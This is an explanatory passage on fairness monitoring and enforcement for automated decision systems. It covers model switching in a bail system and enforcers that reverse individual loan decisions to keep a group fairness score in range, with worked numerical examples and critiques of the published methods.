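A first comparison of five models, on 2,000 cases per run, had no consistent winner. One model came first in four runs, another in three, another in two and another in one. The fifth never came first, so the researchers dropped it and used the other four in the later tests.

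With more memory, the system switched models less often, averaging 34 switches per run with 5% memory, 20 with 10% and 16 with 25%. Less switching is an advantage because two similar defendants can receive different bails if the system changes models between their cases. But more memory also moved the system's choices further from those it would have made without memory. The measure of this difference rose from about 164 with 5% memory to 244 with 25%.

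In 89% of the cases where the system replaced a model early, the ranking at the end of the window also supported replacing it. This share was 81% with a threshold of 5% and 92% with a threshold of 25%. When the final ranking supported the replacement, the new model was the top-ranked one 93% of the time.

These figures are weak evidence that the method makes bail fairer, because they were measured against the method's own ranking. The early decision and the final ranking also came from the same Beta distributions, so they would tend to agree even if the ranking were poor. Anisetti and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of error doesn't show absolute quality.

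The experiments also introduced no artificial degradation, so they can't show how many faults the system would miss or how quickly it would react. Because the models were so alike, many of the switches may have been due to chance. A stronger test would make one model depend more heavily on race starting on a known date, then compare the variance of the bail amounts actually set with and without automatic replacement.

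The lender can't use the bail-variance score, because its models don't receive the group attribute and would pass every test. A test of whether a 5% change in income flips the decision would fit the method better. Demographic parity is harder to use, because the system would have to score batches of decisions, making each window much longer.

### Overriding individual decisions

An enforcer leaves the model in place and reverses some of its decisions to keep a score in range. Suppose the lender wants to reduce the 8-point gap in its trace to 5 points. An enforcer could approve six more applicants from B, which would raise B's approval rate to 55%, or refuse 24 more from A, which would lower A's rate to 57%. The approvals would expose the lender to more defaults, while the refusals would deny loans to people the model had approved, most of whom would probably have repaid.

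Cano and colleagues describe ways to limit these costs when the score has to be in range only at the end of a window. One enforcer assigns a cost to each reversal. For every possible sequence of decisions, it calculates in advance the lowest expected cost of guaranteeing that the score ends in range. It then reverses a decision only if doing so lowers that expected cost.

Another enforcer allows a small risk of missing the target and changes a decision only when that decision would make the risk too high. Suppose the lender wants to approve at least 90 of its next 200 applicants from B, with 95% confidence, and the model's underlying approval rate for B is 52%. After 150 applicants and 70 approvals, the chance of reaching 90 without intervention is about 97%. One more refusal lowers it to about 96%. A second in a row would lower it to about 94%, below the required 95%, so the enforcer changes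 that refusal to an approval.

The published rule for this enforcer reverses any decision that leaves the chance below the required level, even an approval that raised it. This is harmless if the chance starts above that level, because one of the two possible decisions will always keep it there. But if the target were 110 approvals, the chance would start at about 22%, and the rule would begin by reversing approvals as well as refusals. A builder should let the rule reverse only decisions that move the score away from the target.

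Both enforcers assume a known, constant underlying approval rate, but a lender knows the rate only within an interval, and it may drift. Cano and colleagues leave combining monitoring with enforcement to future work. They also note that a group-fairness enforcer run over successive windows no longer ensures fairness with certainty, and that the remaining guarantee depends on who applies. Their results are theoretical, so they don't show how many reversals a real lender would need.

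In the example, the applicant whose refusal the enforcer reversed may have had a score of 0.41, while someone who applied a week earlier with a score of 0.59 was refused. Cano and colleagues suggest the gentler option of lowering the approval threshold for one group. This would approve the refused applicants with the highest scores, whenever they applied. Both methods require each applicant's group when the decision is made, and using that information may be unlawful.

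A lender that uses an enforcer should keep scoring the model's original decisions as well as the final ones. If it scored only the final decisions, it could see a steady gap of 5 points and miss that the enforcer was reversing more decisions every month. A rising number of reversals is a sign that the model or its applicants have changed.
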